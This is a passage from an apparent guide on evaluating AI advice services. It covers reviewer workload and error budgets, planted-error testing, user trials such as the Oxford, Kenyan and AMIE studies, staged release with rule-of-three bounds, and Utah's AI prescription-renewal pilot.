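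This matters for a service whose main aim is to limit serious errors. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than the usual arrangement when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences held for the example line's 3,050 flagged answers, of which 600 contain serious errors, the tree would let through about 255 more sound answers and about 71 more serious errors. The service would appear more accurate overall while putting more people at risk. For severe hazards, taking the more cautious option whenever the person and the AI disagree would be safer, though it would mean accepting some unnecessary referrals.

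The tree also requires questions with a fixed set of answers, because two pieces of free-text advice rarely agree or disagree as a whole. It would suit decisions within a conversation, such as whether to renew a prescription, send somebody to hospital or tell them they qualify for a benefit. No one in these datasets worked inside a live tree, so a service would still have to test it in practice. Where experts are scarce, they would be most useful as tiebreakers, because they would review only the disputed cases.

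### How much review the example advice line needs

Reviewers need about 254 hours a month to read the 3,050 answers that one automated check flags. If they find and correct 80% of the 600 serious errors in those answers, 120 remain. The check misses another 400, which leaves 520 serious errors in total, about twice the 250 allowed.

| Arrangement | Hours a month | Serious errors left |
|---|---|---|
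| Review answers flagged by one check | 254 | 520 |
| Review answers flagged by either of two checks | 458 | 424 |
| Approve every answer, with reviewers catching 80% of errors | 4,167 | 200 |
| Approve every answer, with reviewers catching 60% of errors | 4,167 | 400 |

Better reviewers alone can't bring the first arrangement within the budget, since even perfect ones would miss the 400 errors they never see. If reviewers catch 80% of the serious errors they see, the check would have to flag about 94% of all serious errors to meet the budget. Alternatively, the provider could improve the model or narrow its scope until it made about 480 serious errors a month instead of 1,000.

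If reviewers must approve every answer, they need to catch at least 75% of errors to meet the budget. That may be hard to sustain because only one in 50 answers contains a serious error, compared with about one in five flagged answers. Reviewers who approve one sound draft after another have little reason to expect that the next one is dangerous.

Review also has to do better than declining the flagged questions. If the service declined them, people would get about 113 serious errors from other sources, compared with the 120 that get past the reviewers. Review at this standard is therefore no better than declining on serious errors alone. It may still be worthwhile, because it gives 2,450 people the sound answers they came for, and because flagged questions are probably harder than average for the other sources too. But if the reviewers caught only 60% of the errors, 240 would get through,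 and the service would need a much stronger reason to keep answering.

These figures assume that reviewers never reject a sound answer. If they rejected 10% of sound answers, 245 people a month would lose good advice. The Kenyan results suggest that this is a realistic danger.

### Testing the reviewers

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, but a service can measure its own rate by planting known errors in the review queue. The best errors to plant are real mistakes from past conversations, including omissions, because an obvious error, such as an absurd dose, tests very little. Ordinary code should prevent any planted answer from reaching a user, whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, so a service needs several months of results before it ranks individual reviewers.

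Planted errors should also be rare. Adding many to a queue in which only 2% of answers are bad would keep reviewers more alert than usual, so the test would overstate how well they normally catch errors. The service should also include some sound answers that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers reject good advice.

In blind double review, two reviewers check the same answers for natural errors without seeing each other's decisions, and a third settles disagreements, as members of the Kenyan panel did when they classified treatment failures. If one reviewer finds 80 errors and the other finds 75, with 66 in common, the first caught 66 of the second's 75, which gives an estimated catch rate of 88%. This estimate will be too high if both overlook the same kinds of error, which is likely when they trained together or work from the same checklist. Planted errors help reveal what both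 reviewers miss.

For a smaller sample of cases, reviewers can record their own answer before they see the AI's, as in the CORA study. The service can then calculate how often each reviewer follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Doing this for every case would take too long, but a few dozen cases a month would show whether a reviewer tends to follow bad advice or reject good advice.

Time per case and override rates are easy to collect and are most useful for deciding what to look at more closely. A reviewer who approves a long benefits answer in 20 seconds probably hasn't opened its sources, while one who takes ten minutes may be careful or may have the hardest cases. A falling override rate could mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading, and only their results on planted errors can show which.

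The case for rotating reviewers rests more on common sense than on direct evidence. Reviewers who spend part of the week advising people keep practising the skill that review depends on. Moving them between topics and partners also makes it less likely that one person's blind spot will affect every answer on a subject. A service should rotate people only among subjects they know well, since a housing specialist who reviews tax advice has little to rely on except the AI's answer.

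## Testing the whole system with its users

A service with a good model, sensible checks and careful reviewers can still fail its users if they leave out a vital fact, misread a correct answer or never act on it. A provider can find out whether this happens only by testing the complete service with people like those who will use it.

Testing the model alone is still worthwhile, because each test finds a different fault. If the model gives bad advice when it has all the facts, the provider needs a better model or better sources. If it gives good advice with all the facts but users come away with bad advice, the likely fault is in the questions the service asks or how it presents its answers. If people get good advice but end up no better off, they may have been unable to follow it, or their problem may not have depended on advice.

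### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test needs real users, or people who behave like them. A doctor who types a tidy summary of symptoms into a chatbot has already selected and organized the relevant facts, which patients find hard to do. People paid to act out a written scenario are more realistic, but the scenario gives them the facts, and they aren't frightened or in pain.

The test should also randomly assign some users to a control group that uses its normal resources. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to prepare for a medical appointment with either a plain chatbot or one that had detailed instructions for the task. Both chatbots used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Afterwards, 73.8% of people who used the chatbot with instructions felt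 prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. This is good evidence that the instructions helped, but it doesn't show that either chatbot is better than a web search or a list of questions on paper, because the study had no group without a chatbot.

Groups that start out alike can also become different if researchers drop people later. Tan and colleagues removed empty, off-topic and some other conversations, which left 50% of the people who started with the structured chatbot and 42% of those who started with the plain one. What people typed depended partly on their chatbot, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than which chatbot they used. Counting everyone assigned to each group avoids this problem.

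Graders should not know which group an answer came from. In the same study, three clinicians rated conversations without knowing the study's design, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings. A provider therefore can't use satisfaction scores in place of expert review.

The team should choose its main outcome in advance and publish the choice. If it tests a useless system on 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect.

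Where possible, that outcome should be something people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. The experiment can't show whether the advice was good, because a donation has no right answer. But a survey of preferences alone would have made the AI look more influential than it was. Much of the research on health chatbots has the same weakness as such a survey. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, and their evidence came mainly from people's own accounts of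 their views and use.

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is the best-known test of this kind. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They all agreed on the right action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed plausible diagnoses for each scenario.

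The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, chose an action and named the conditions behind the choice. The team had registered its design and analysis plan beforehand.

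The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and searched the users' conversations for relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

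The control group did better than the people with models, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high.

Choosing the right action matters more for safety. People with a model did so in under 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. The models were also weaker on this question, choosing the right action only 56.3% of the time on average when used alone. Part of the problem was therefore the models' judgement about urgency, which better conversation wouldn't fix.

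### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. That drop of 26 percentage points suggests that the models often lacked facts they needed. A larger drop, of at least another 34 points, came after the conversation, when users gave final answers that left out a relevant condition the model had mentioned.

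Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the user added more symptoms later. Chatbots often do little to get the missing information. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a Google project, an ordinary health assistant asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies. A redesigned version asked specific clarifying questions in 96% of conversations.

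Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. When a service offers several possibilities and leaves the choice to the user, the model alone would usually choose better.

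The models caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice was for one to seek emergency care and for the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models' scores on standard exam questions were poor predictors of these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where people using it scored below 20%.

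The use of written scenarios makes the size of the loss in real use uncertain. Someone with a real headache doesn't have to recall from a written description that it came on suddenly, and has more reason to keep asking questions than a volunteer paid £2.25. But a real patient may not realise that the sudden onset matters, whereas a written scenario draws attention to it.

### User studies with newer models

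The Oxford study tested participants between August and October 2024, and all three models it used are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

Even when tested without users, newer models have not always given better advice about when to seek care. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall than older ones. The leading models of late 2026 may do better, but a provider should test this skill directly rather than infer it from exam scores.

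People in other settings have gained a lot from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who had a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one case, a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students probably know better than the public which facts to give a model and which suggestions to take seriously. The difficulty of the cases may also matter, since the Oxford scenarios described common conditions that many people could recognise or look up.

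The study by Tan and colleagues suggests that a service can repair some of the damage by organising the conversation. Their structured chatbot asked for context, explained what to expect, proposed questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. Clinicians judged its help comprehensive in 67.2% of the completed sessions they reviewed, compared with 50.6% for the plain chatbot. But people completed the preparation in only 58% of all conversations, and the clinicians did not rate the abandoned ones.

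None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with a leading 2026 model. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, the registration of a completed trial in China, describes a similar comparison. Members of the public first guess a diagnosis and a course of action unaided, then get help from either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Until a provider has results from a test like this on its own service, it should assume that users will do noticeably worse than the model does alone.

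### Two studies of one tool in Kenya

Penda Health has tested AI Consult, its alert tool for clinicians, in two studies. Together they show that a system can improve the recorded quality of care without a clear effect on patients' health.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* covers Penda's rollout of AI Consult in early 2025, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

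These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies that the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits where it wasn't used. Most of these errors can't have been serious.

The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a problem that the tool rated red still unresolved. Penda then made the alerts faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the share fell to 20% among those who could see the alerts. A one-month test would have measured mainly the early problems with the rollout.

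The 13% figure warrants some caution. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance about whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, which may have made the same care look better. OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the visits in place of physicians, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, possibly because clinicians had learned from the tool to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

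Agweyu and colleagues followed with a trial whose main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and two physicians then judged each reported failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

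The trial randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who used the tool for one patient would probably remember its advice when treating the next. Experts rated the notes and treatment plans better with AI, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it. The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours AI.

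### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Clinicians without AI did slightly better on the raw percentages, but those with AI did better on the adjusted odds. The most likely explanation is that the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 8.6% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13% respectively.

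An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Treatment fails more often at clinic A than at clinic B, perhaps because clinic A's patients are sicker, and the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 2,400 (3%) | 48 of 1,200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

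AI does better at each clinic but worse in total because most of its patients went to clinic A. The trial's adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. Separate estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, although each was very uncertain.

The adjusted figure is the better guide here. The researchers used this kind of adjustment in all their analyses, which makes it less likely that they chose it to get a more flattering number. A provider can make disputes over which figure to use less likely by randomising staff separately within each office, as Penda did in its rollout, and by checking during the study that each office supplies similar numbers to both groups.

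### Why better process need not show up in outcomes

The quality of notes, diagnoses and treatment plans is a process measure (what the service did), while treatment failure is an outcome measure (what happened to the patient). One can improve without the other for several reasons.

Most of Penda's patients recovered whatever the clinician did. The rollout's raters found treatment errors in over half of visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, so most such errors evidently don't cause treatment to fail within two weeks. Some may cause harm that a 14-day follow-up would miss, since untreated high blood pressure, for example, can take years to do damage.

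Records may also have improved more than care did, because AI Consult's users can copy its suggestions into their notes. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly or whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. The trial's review of red alerts showed that clinicians often followed only part of the tool's advice.

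Outcome measures have faults too. In the rollout, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. People may have been happier to leave with a prescription. If so, a service that judged itself by how few patients went elsewhere would have a reason to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics.

A process measure is most convincing when other evidence connects it to the outcome. If more eligible grandparents submit a correct claim for Guardian's Allowance, more of them will almost certainly receive the money. A longer explanation of the rules is not directly connected to whether they receive it.

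### How many people a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If a bad result is expected in a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A study that randomises clinicians needs even more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5, and the numbers in this table include the same adjustment.

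| What the study measures | Difference to detect | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors, as rated by experts | 57% and 50% | about 2,400 |
| Treatment failure | 2% and 1% | about 6,900 |
| Treatment failure | 2% and 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% and 1.74% | about 128,000 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.4% and 0.3% | about 164,000 |

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Its target of 9,000 patients was higher than the table's because it also allowed for people who could not be reached. But a halving was optimistic. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the rollout, the rate would drop only to 1.74%, and a trial of 9,000 would probably miss the difference.

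Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. They considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and effort.

A trial needs far fewer people when every patient contributes to the measure. The same trial detected a drop in antibiotic spending of about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. It could detect such a small change partly because it had a spending figure for every patient, while only about one in 50 had a treatment failure.

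### What a smaller organisation can do

A charity or council can afford a useful test of its advice, even though it can't run a trial of 100,000 people. The Oxford team paid its participants about £3,000 in total, although the doctors' and researchers' time would add to that.

Testing can start with simulated users, which are language models told to play someone with a problem. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test health chatbots for India, Kenya and South Africa, and the chatbots were improved between rounds. In India, the chatbot at first wrongly accepted 4 of 18 simulated users who were ineligible or needed a referral. By the end, it accepted none of 14. The test software can also have faults. In Kenya, it carried memories from one scenario into the next until the last of four rounds, so some of the apparent improvement there may have come from fixing the test.

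Simulated users can't replace people in these tests. In the Oxford study, simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never, which real people don't do. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well people did on it. Simulation is useful for finding obvious faults before people test the system, but it can't reliably estimate how often users will go wrong.

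The organisation can then recruit people who resemble its users and randomly give each person either the new service or their usual resources. Difficult questions make a small test more informative. Suppose the organisation running the example advice line wants to show that the line's serious error rate is 2%, compared with 3.7% for people's usual resources. With ordinary questions, it would need about 1,500 people in each group. With harder questions, which people get wrong 20% of the time using their usual resources and 10% using the line, about 200 in each group would be enough. The result wouldn't give the error rate on everyday questions, but it would show whether the service helps with difficult ones, where people need help most.

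Recording each person's answer before and after they get help, as in the Huazhong trial, also reduces the number of participants needed, because it removes much of the variation between people. Several small organisations could share one set of cases and one scoring guide, then combine their results. Reading even 30 conversations in full takes little effort, and in the Oxford study it revealed failures that could not be explained from the overall scores.

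To measure outcomes, a small service can contact a sample of users and ask whether they took the next concrete step, such as submitting the claim or seeing the doctor. It should contact the control group in the same way, since a follow-up call may itself prompt people to act.

### What "no safety signal" means

Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious adverse events during the trial: 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths. Independent reviewers found that AI Consult had caused none of them, so the researchers reported "no safety signal" in these events.

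That is reassuring about frequent or obvious harm, but it doesn't establish that the tool is as safe as ordinary care. Among the patients analysed, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true odds with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 70% lower to nearly twice as high. The paper's summary describes the assistance as "safe", while its more careful discussion warns against reading the result as proof of equal safety. To support a claim of equal safety, researchers would have to state beforehand how much extra harm they would consider unacceptable, then enrol enough patients to rule it out.

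Reviewing events one by one also tends to miss omissions. During Penda's rollout, staff filed 12 safety reports, and reviewers found no case where the tool's advice had created a new risk. But in three cases the tool had failed to suggest something safer, including one where a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. In three others, clinicians with access had missed or ignored an alert that might have prevented harm. One of these was the death of a baby with low oxygen levels. It happened in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on screen. In the tool's favour, it had been running silently in three cases among clinicians without access, including another death, and had flagged the danger.

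A clean record also applies only to the conditions of the study. The Kenyan trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, and a clinician made every decision, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if the same model advised patients directly.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study closer to that situation, at a single hospital. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although up to six conversations needed a correction or an addition from them. Because nobody took histories the ordinary way for comparison, it is unclear whether that would have needed more corrections or fewer. With only 98 patients, a problem that affects one patient in 100 also had about a 37% chance of not appearing.

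## Releasing the system in stages

A trial includes only some of the people and questions that a service will handle after launch, so a provider shouldn't open the service to everyone as soon as the trial ends. In a staged release, the provider widens use or reduces human review one step at a time, and takes each step only if the results of the previous one were good enough. The provider decides beforehand what counts as good enough and what would make it stop.

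### From silent running to sampled review

The safest way to begin is to run the system silently beside current practice. The system answers real questions, but users see only the existing service's answers. Experts later grade both sets, which compares the system with the baseline on the same cases. A silent run can't test a full conversation, because the system can't ask its own questions and has to work from what users told the existing service.

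Next, a qualified person approves every answer before the user sees it. If nobody is harmed at this stage, it may be because the reviewer stopped every dangerous draft. The provider should therefore keep every original draft and have other experts grade a sample to find out what would happen without the reviewer.

After that, answers go straight to users and reviewers read all of them afterwards, so delays in reviewing matter a great deal. Suppose the example advice line handles 300 conversations a day at this stage and 0.5% of them, or 1.5 a day, contain a serious error. If reviewers are one day behind, one or two people at any time have seriously wrong advice that nobody has checked, and that number rises to about 21 if reviewers are two weeks behind.

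In the last stage, reviewers read only a sample. A draft here means an answer that has been through the automated checks but not a human reviewer. The example line might set these rules.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Reasons to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | At most 12 serious errors in 800 drafts, which puts the rate below 2.5% | Any error with a budget of zero, such as telling a suicidal user that no help is needed |
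| Every answer reviewed first | At most 5 serious errors in 2,100 drafts, which puts the rate below 0.5% | Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors |
| Every answer reviewed afterwards | At most 5 serious errors in another 2,100 answers, and no group of users worse off than without the service | Any error with a budget of zero, a sixth serious error, or a growing backlog of reviews |
| Sampled review | None, as this stage continues | The samples suggest that the service is exceeding its error budget |

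The limit on serious errors in drafts is looser at first because reviewers who catch 80% of them would reduce a rate of 2.5% to the line's target of 0.5%. Once answers go straight to users, the drafts have to meet that target without review. A system that is good enough to use with full review may therefore make far too many serious errors to use with less.

A sixth serious error ends the third stage early, because the system can no longer pass and continuing would only expose more people to such errors. The service can then stay open by going back to full review, which protects users from most bad answers and still helps those who would otherwise have done nothing.

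### What a run without failures shows

If serious errors occur at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate when no serious errors have been seen. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is 3% after 100 conversations, 1.2% after 250 and 0.3% after 1,000. For a service with 50,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean 150 serious errors a month.

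By this rule, the example line needs 600 conversations without a serious error to show that its serious error rate is below 0.5%. But a good system will often fail such a test by bad luck. A larger test that allows a few errors gives the same assurance, and more good systems will pass it.

| Serious errors allowed | Conversations needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.25% passes |
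|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 22% |
| 1 | 950 | 31% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 39% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 57% |

The team has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it checks the results every week and moves to the next stage as soon as they are favourable, it will pass unsafe systems more often than the planned 5%.

The bound also holds only if later conversations resemble the tested ones. Suppose a service gives seriously wrong advice in 10% of conversations about immigration and never on other subjects. In a test of 1,000 conversations, ten concern immigration, and there is a 35% chance that all ten go well. If they do, the team concludes that its error rate is below 0.3%. If a charity for migrants later recommends the service and immigration grows to 20% of conversations, the true rate becomes 2%, nearly seven times the bound.

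Missed errors also weaken the bound. If graders recognise only 60% of serious errors, finding none in 100 conversations rules out rates above 5%, not 3%. And if the 100 conversations come from 30 people who each asked several similar questions, they provide less evidence than conversations with 100 separate users would.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful early stage of release. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults used AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE asked about their symptoms in a text chat and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

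A physician watched each chat through a video call with screen-sharing, and had to interrupt for any of four reasons:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- significant distress caused by the chat
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

No physician stopped a chat. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of similar chats could still require a stop.

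"Similar" covers a fairly narrow group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues excluded people with a known pregnancy because of ethics board restrictions, and people with mental health complaints because they had not tested AMIE on such complaints, even in simulations. Participants also needed a single main complaint, English as their primary language and a device other than a mobile phone. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent-care patients, among whom people over 60 made more than half of the visits. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often AMIE would fail an older patient who has several complaints and only a mobile phone.

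The system may also have made errors even though no physician stopped a chat. The physician talked to the patient after each chat and corrected any mistakes, so an error could need correcting without being grounds for a stop. Live Well News reported that physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations. If the true count was six, the rate among similar patients could plausibly be from 2% to 13%. Before removing the watching physician, a service would need to know how serious the problems in those six conversations were.

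Live Well News gave the number of patients as 98, probably because it counted only those who attended their appointment. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that 100 people completed the chat and 98 of them attended.

The study also ran part of AMIE silently, having it write a plan for managing each patient's condition that neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Three clinicians then rated the plans and diagnoses from AMIE and the doctors without knowing which were which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam point out that the doctors could examine patients and read their records, while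 AMIE could do neither.

The doctors had another advantage in that they could read AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before seeing the patient, so the study didn't compare AMIE with doctors working alone. This also complicates the finding that AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. The final diagnosis came from the patient's chart eight weeks later, and in some cases it was only the doctor's judgement, which AMIE may have influenced. The more convincing evidence is that AMIE's accuracy remained high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

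These results justify a larger study with a control group and continued supervision, but not letting AMIE advise patients alone. Brodeur and colleagues call only for further research.

### The phases of Utah's prescription pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic specifies how physician review will shrink during their pilot. The agreement has three phases and no silent stage.

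| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What Doctronic starts to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | How often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree, and technical success |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

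Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care appointments in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study resembled a silent run, but on a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care mostly deals with new problems, whereas a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription.

Published accounts differ on how the first 250 are counted. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes review of the first 250 renewals "for a given drug class". The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients across all drugs, as does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis first published by *JAMA Health Forum*. The Office's director can amend these terms in writing.

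The difference matters because the permitted drugs fall into at least nine classes. Counting by class would have required physicians to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. With 250 patients in total, some drugs may never come up. If ten of those patients take a blood thinner and all ten renewals are sound, the true share of unsound ones could still be as high as 26%. A better rule would count separately for each group of drugs with the same main hazard, and keep full review for any group with too few cases.

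There is also confusion about phase two. Under the agreement, physicians review every decision, but Fierce Healthcare describes the phase as a check of 10% of cases. If each patient had one renewal and none was harmful, 1,000 reviews would put the rate of harmful renewals below 0.3%, while a 10% sample would only put it below 3%.

Evidence accumulates slowly in phase three. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians read 50 of them, a month in which they found no harmful renewals would only rule out harm rates above about 6%. Ruling out rates above 0.5% would take a year of such months. Because physicians review the smallest share of renewals in phase three, when the AI has the most freedom, the case for entering that phase has to rest mostly on what they found in the first two.

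Before moving to phase two, Doctronic must show "consistent safety" as well as reach its 250th patient, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the medical board. The department also writes that the state can change or cancel the pilot if the system misses safety benchmarks. But the agreement sets no pass marks. The Office can end the pilot at any time for any reason, but it has no rule for when to do so.

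### The first results

In the first five months of phase one, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed each disputed case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations.

The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. In every 100 cases, the first physician questioned 9, and the second approved 6 of those. If the two physicians are equally strict, the second would have questioned about 6 of the 91 cases that the first approved.

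| | Second physician approves | Second physician wants more information |
|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | 85% (estimated) | 6% (estimated) |
| First physician wants more information | 6% | 3% |

On this estimate, both physicians would have approved 85% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and they would have agreed with each other in 88% of cases, slightly less often than they agreed with the AI. This fits the statement in the State of Utah's slides that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. Much of the 9% therefore probably reflects ordinary differences between doctors. The 3% of recommended renewals that both physicians questioned deserve more attention.

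Utah has since set pass marks for another pilot. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the company Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and then 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's system would fail at either 91% or 97% agreement.

A fixed number makes it harder for officials to explain away a poor result, but this one may be measuring the wrong thing. If two physicians agree only 88% of the time, a physician in the AI's place would also fail. Psychiatric renewals may produce less disagreement, but if they don't, Legion could pass only if it sent all but the simplest requests to a clinician or if its reviewers became reluctant to object. It would be fairer to require, as suggested earlier for Doctronic, that physicians agree with the AI about as often as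 with each other, as long as renewals that could cause serious harm had their own, much stricter limit.

### Whether agreement with reviewers shows safety

Doctronic's AI agreed with physicians in about 85% of cases. Counting the referrals they thought overcautious, physicians considered about 74% of all requests fit to renew, so a program that renewed every prescription would have agreed with them about 74% of the time. The AI was evidently identifying some of the requests that needed a doctor.

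But the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients have developed a condition that makes their drug dangerous, but don't know it. The AI renews all 10 prescriptions and the physicians approve them. These cases count as agreement, so they raise the system's score.

Automation bias can also raise agreement if reviewers see the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds. The reviewers in Utah were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company would benefit from moving to the next phase. This is a good reason to have outsiders repeat the review, even if the physicians were honest.

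The state could reply, as it argued about medical records, that physicians often renew prescriptions with no more information than the AI has. This argument has some force, because replacing the physician shouldn't make things worse if the AI decides as a physician would on the same facts. However, the pilot has compared the AI only with physicians who read the AI's notes. Nobody has compared its decisions with those of a patient's usual doctor, who may have the full record or remember that the patient fell last month.

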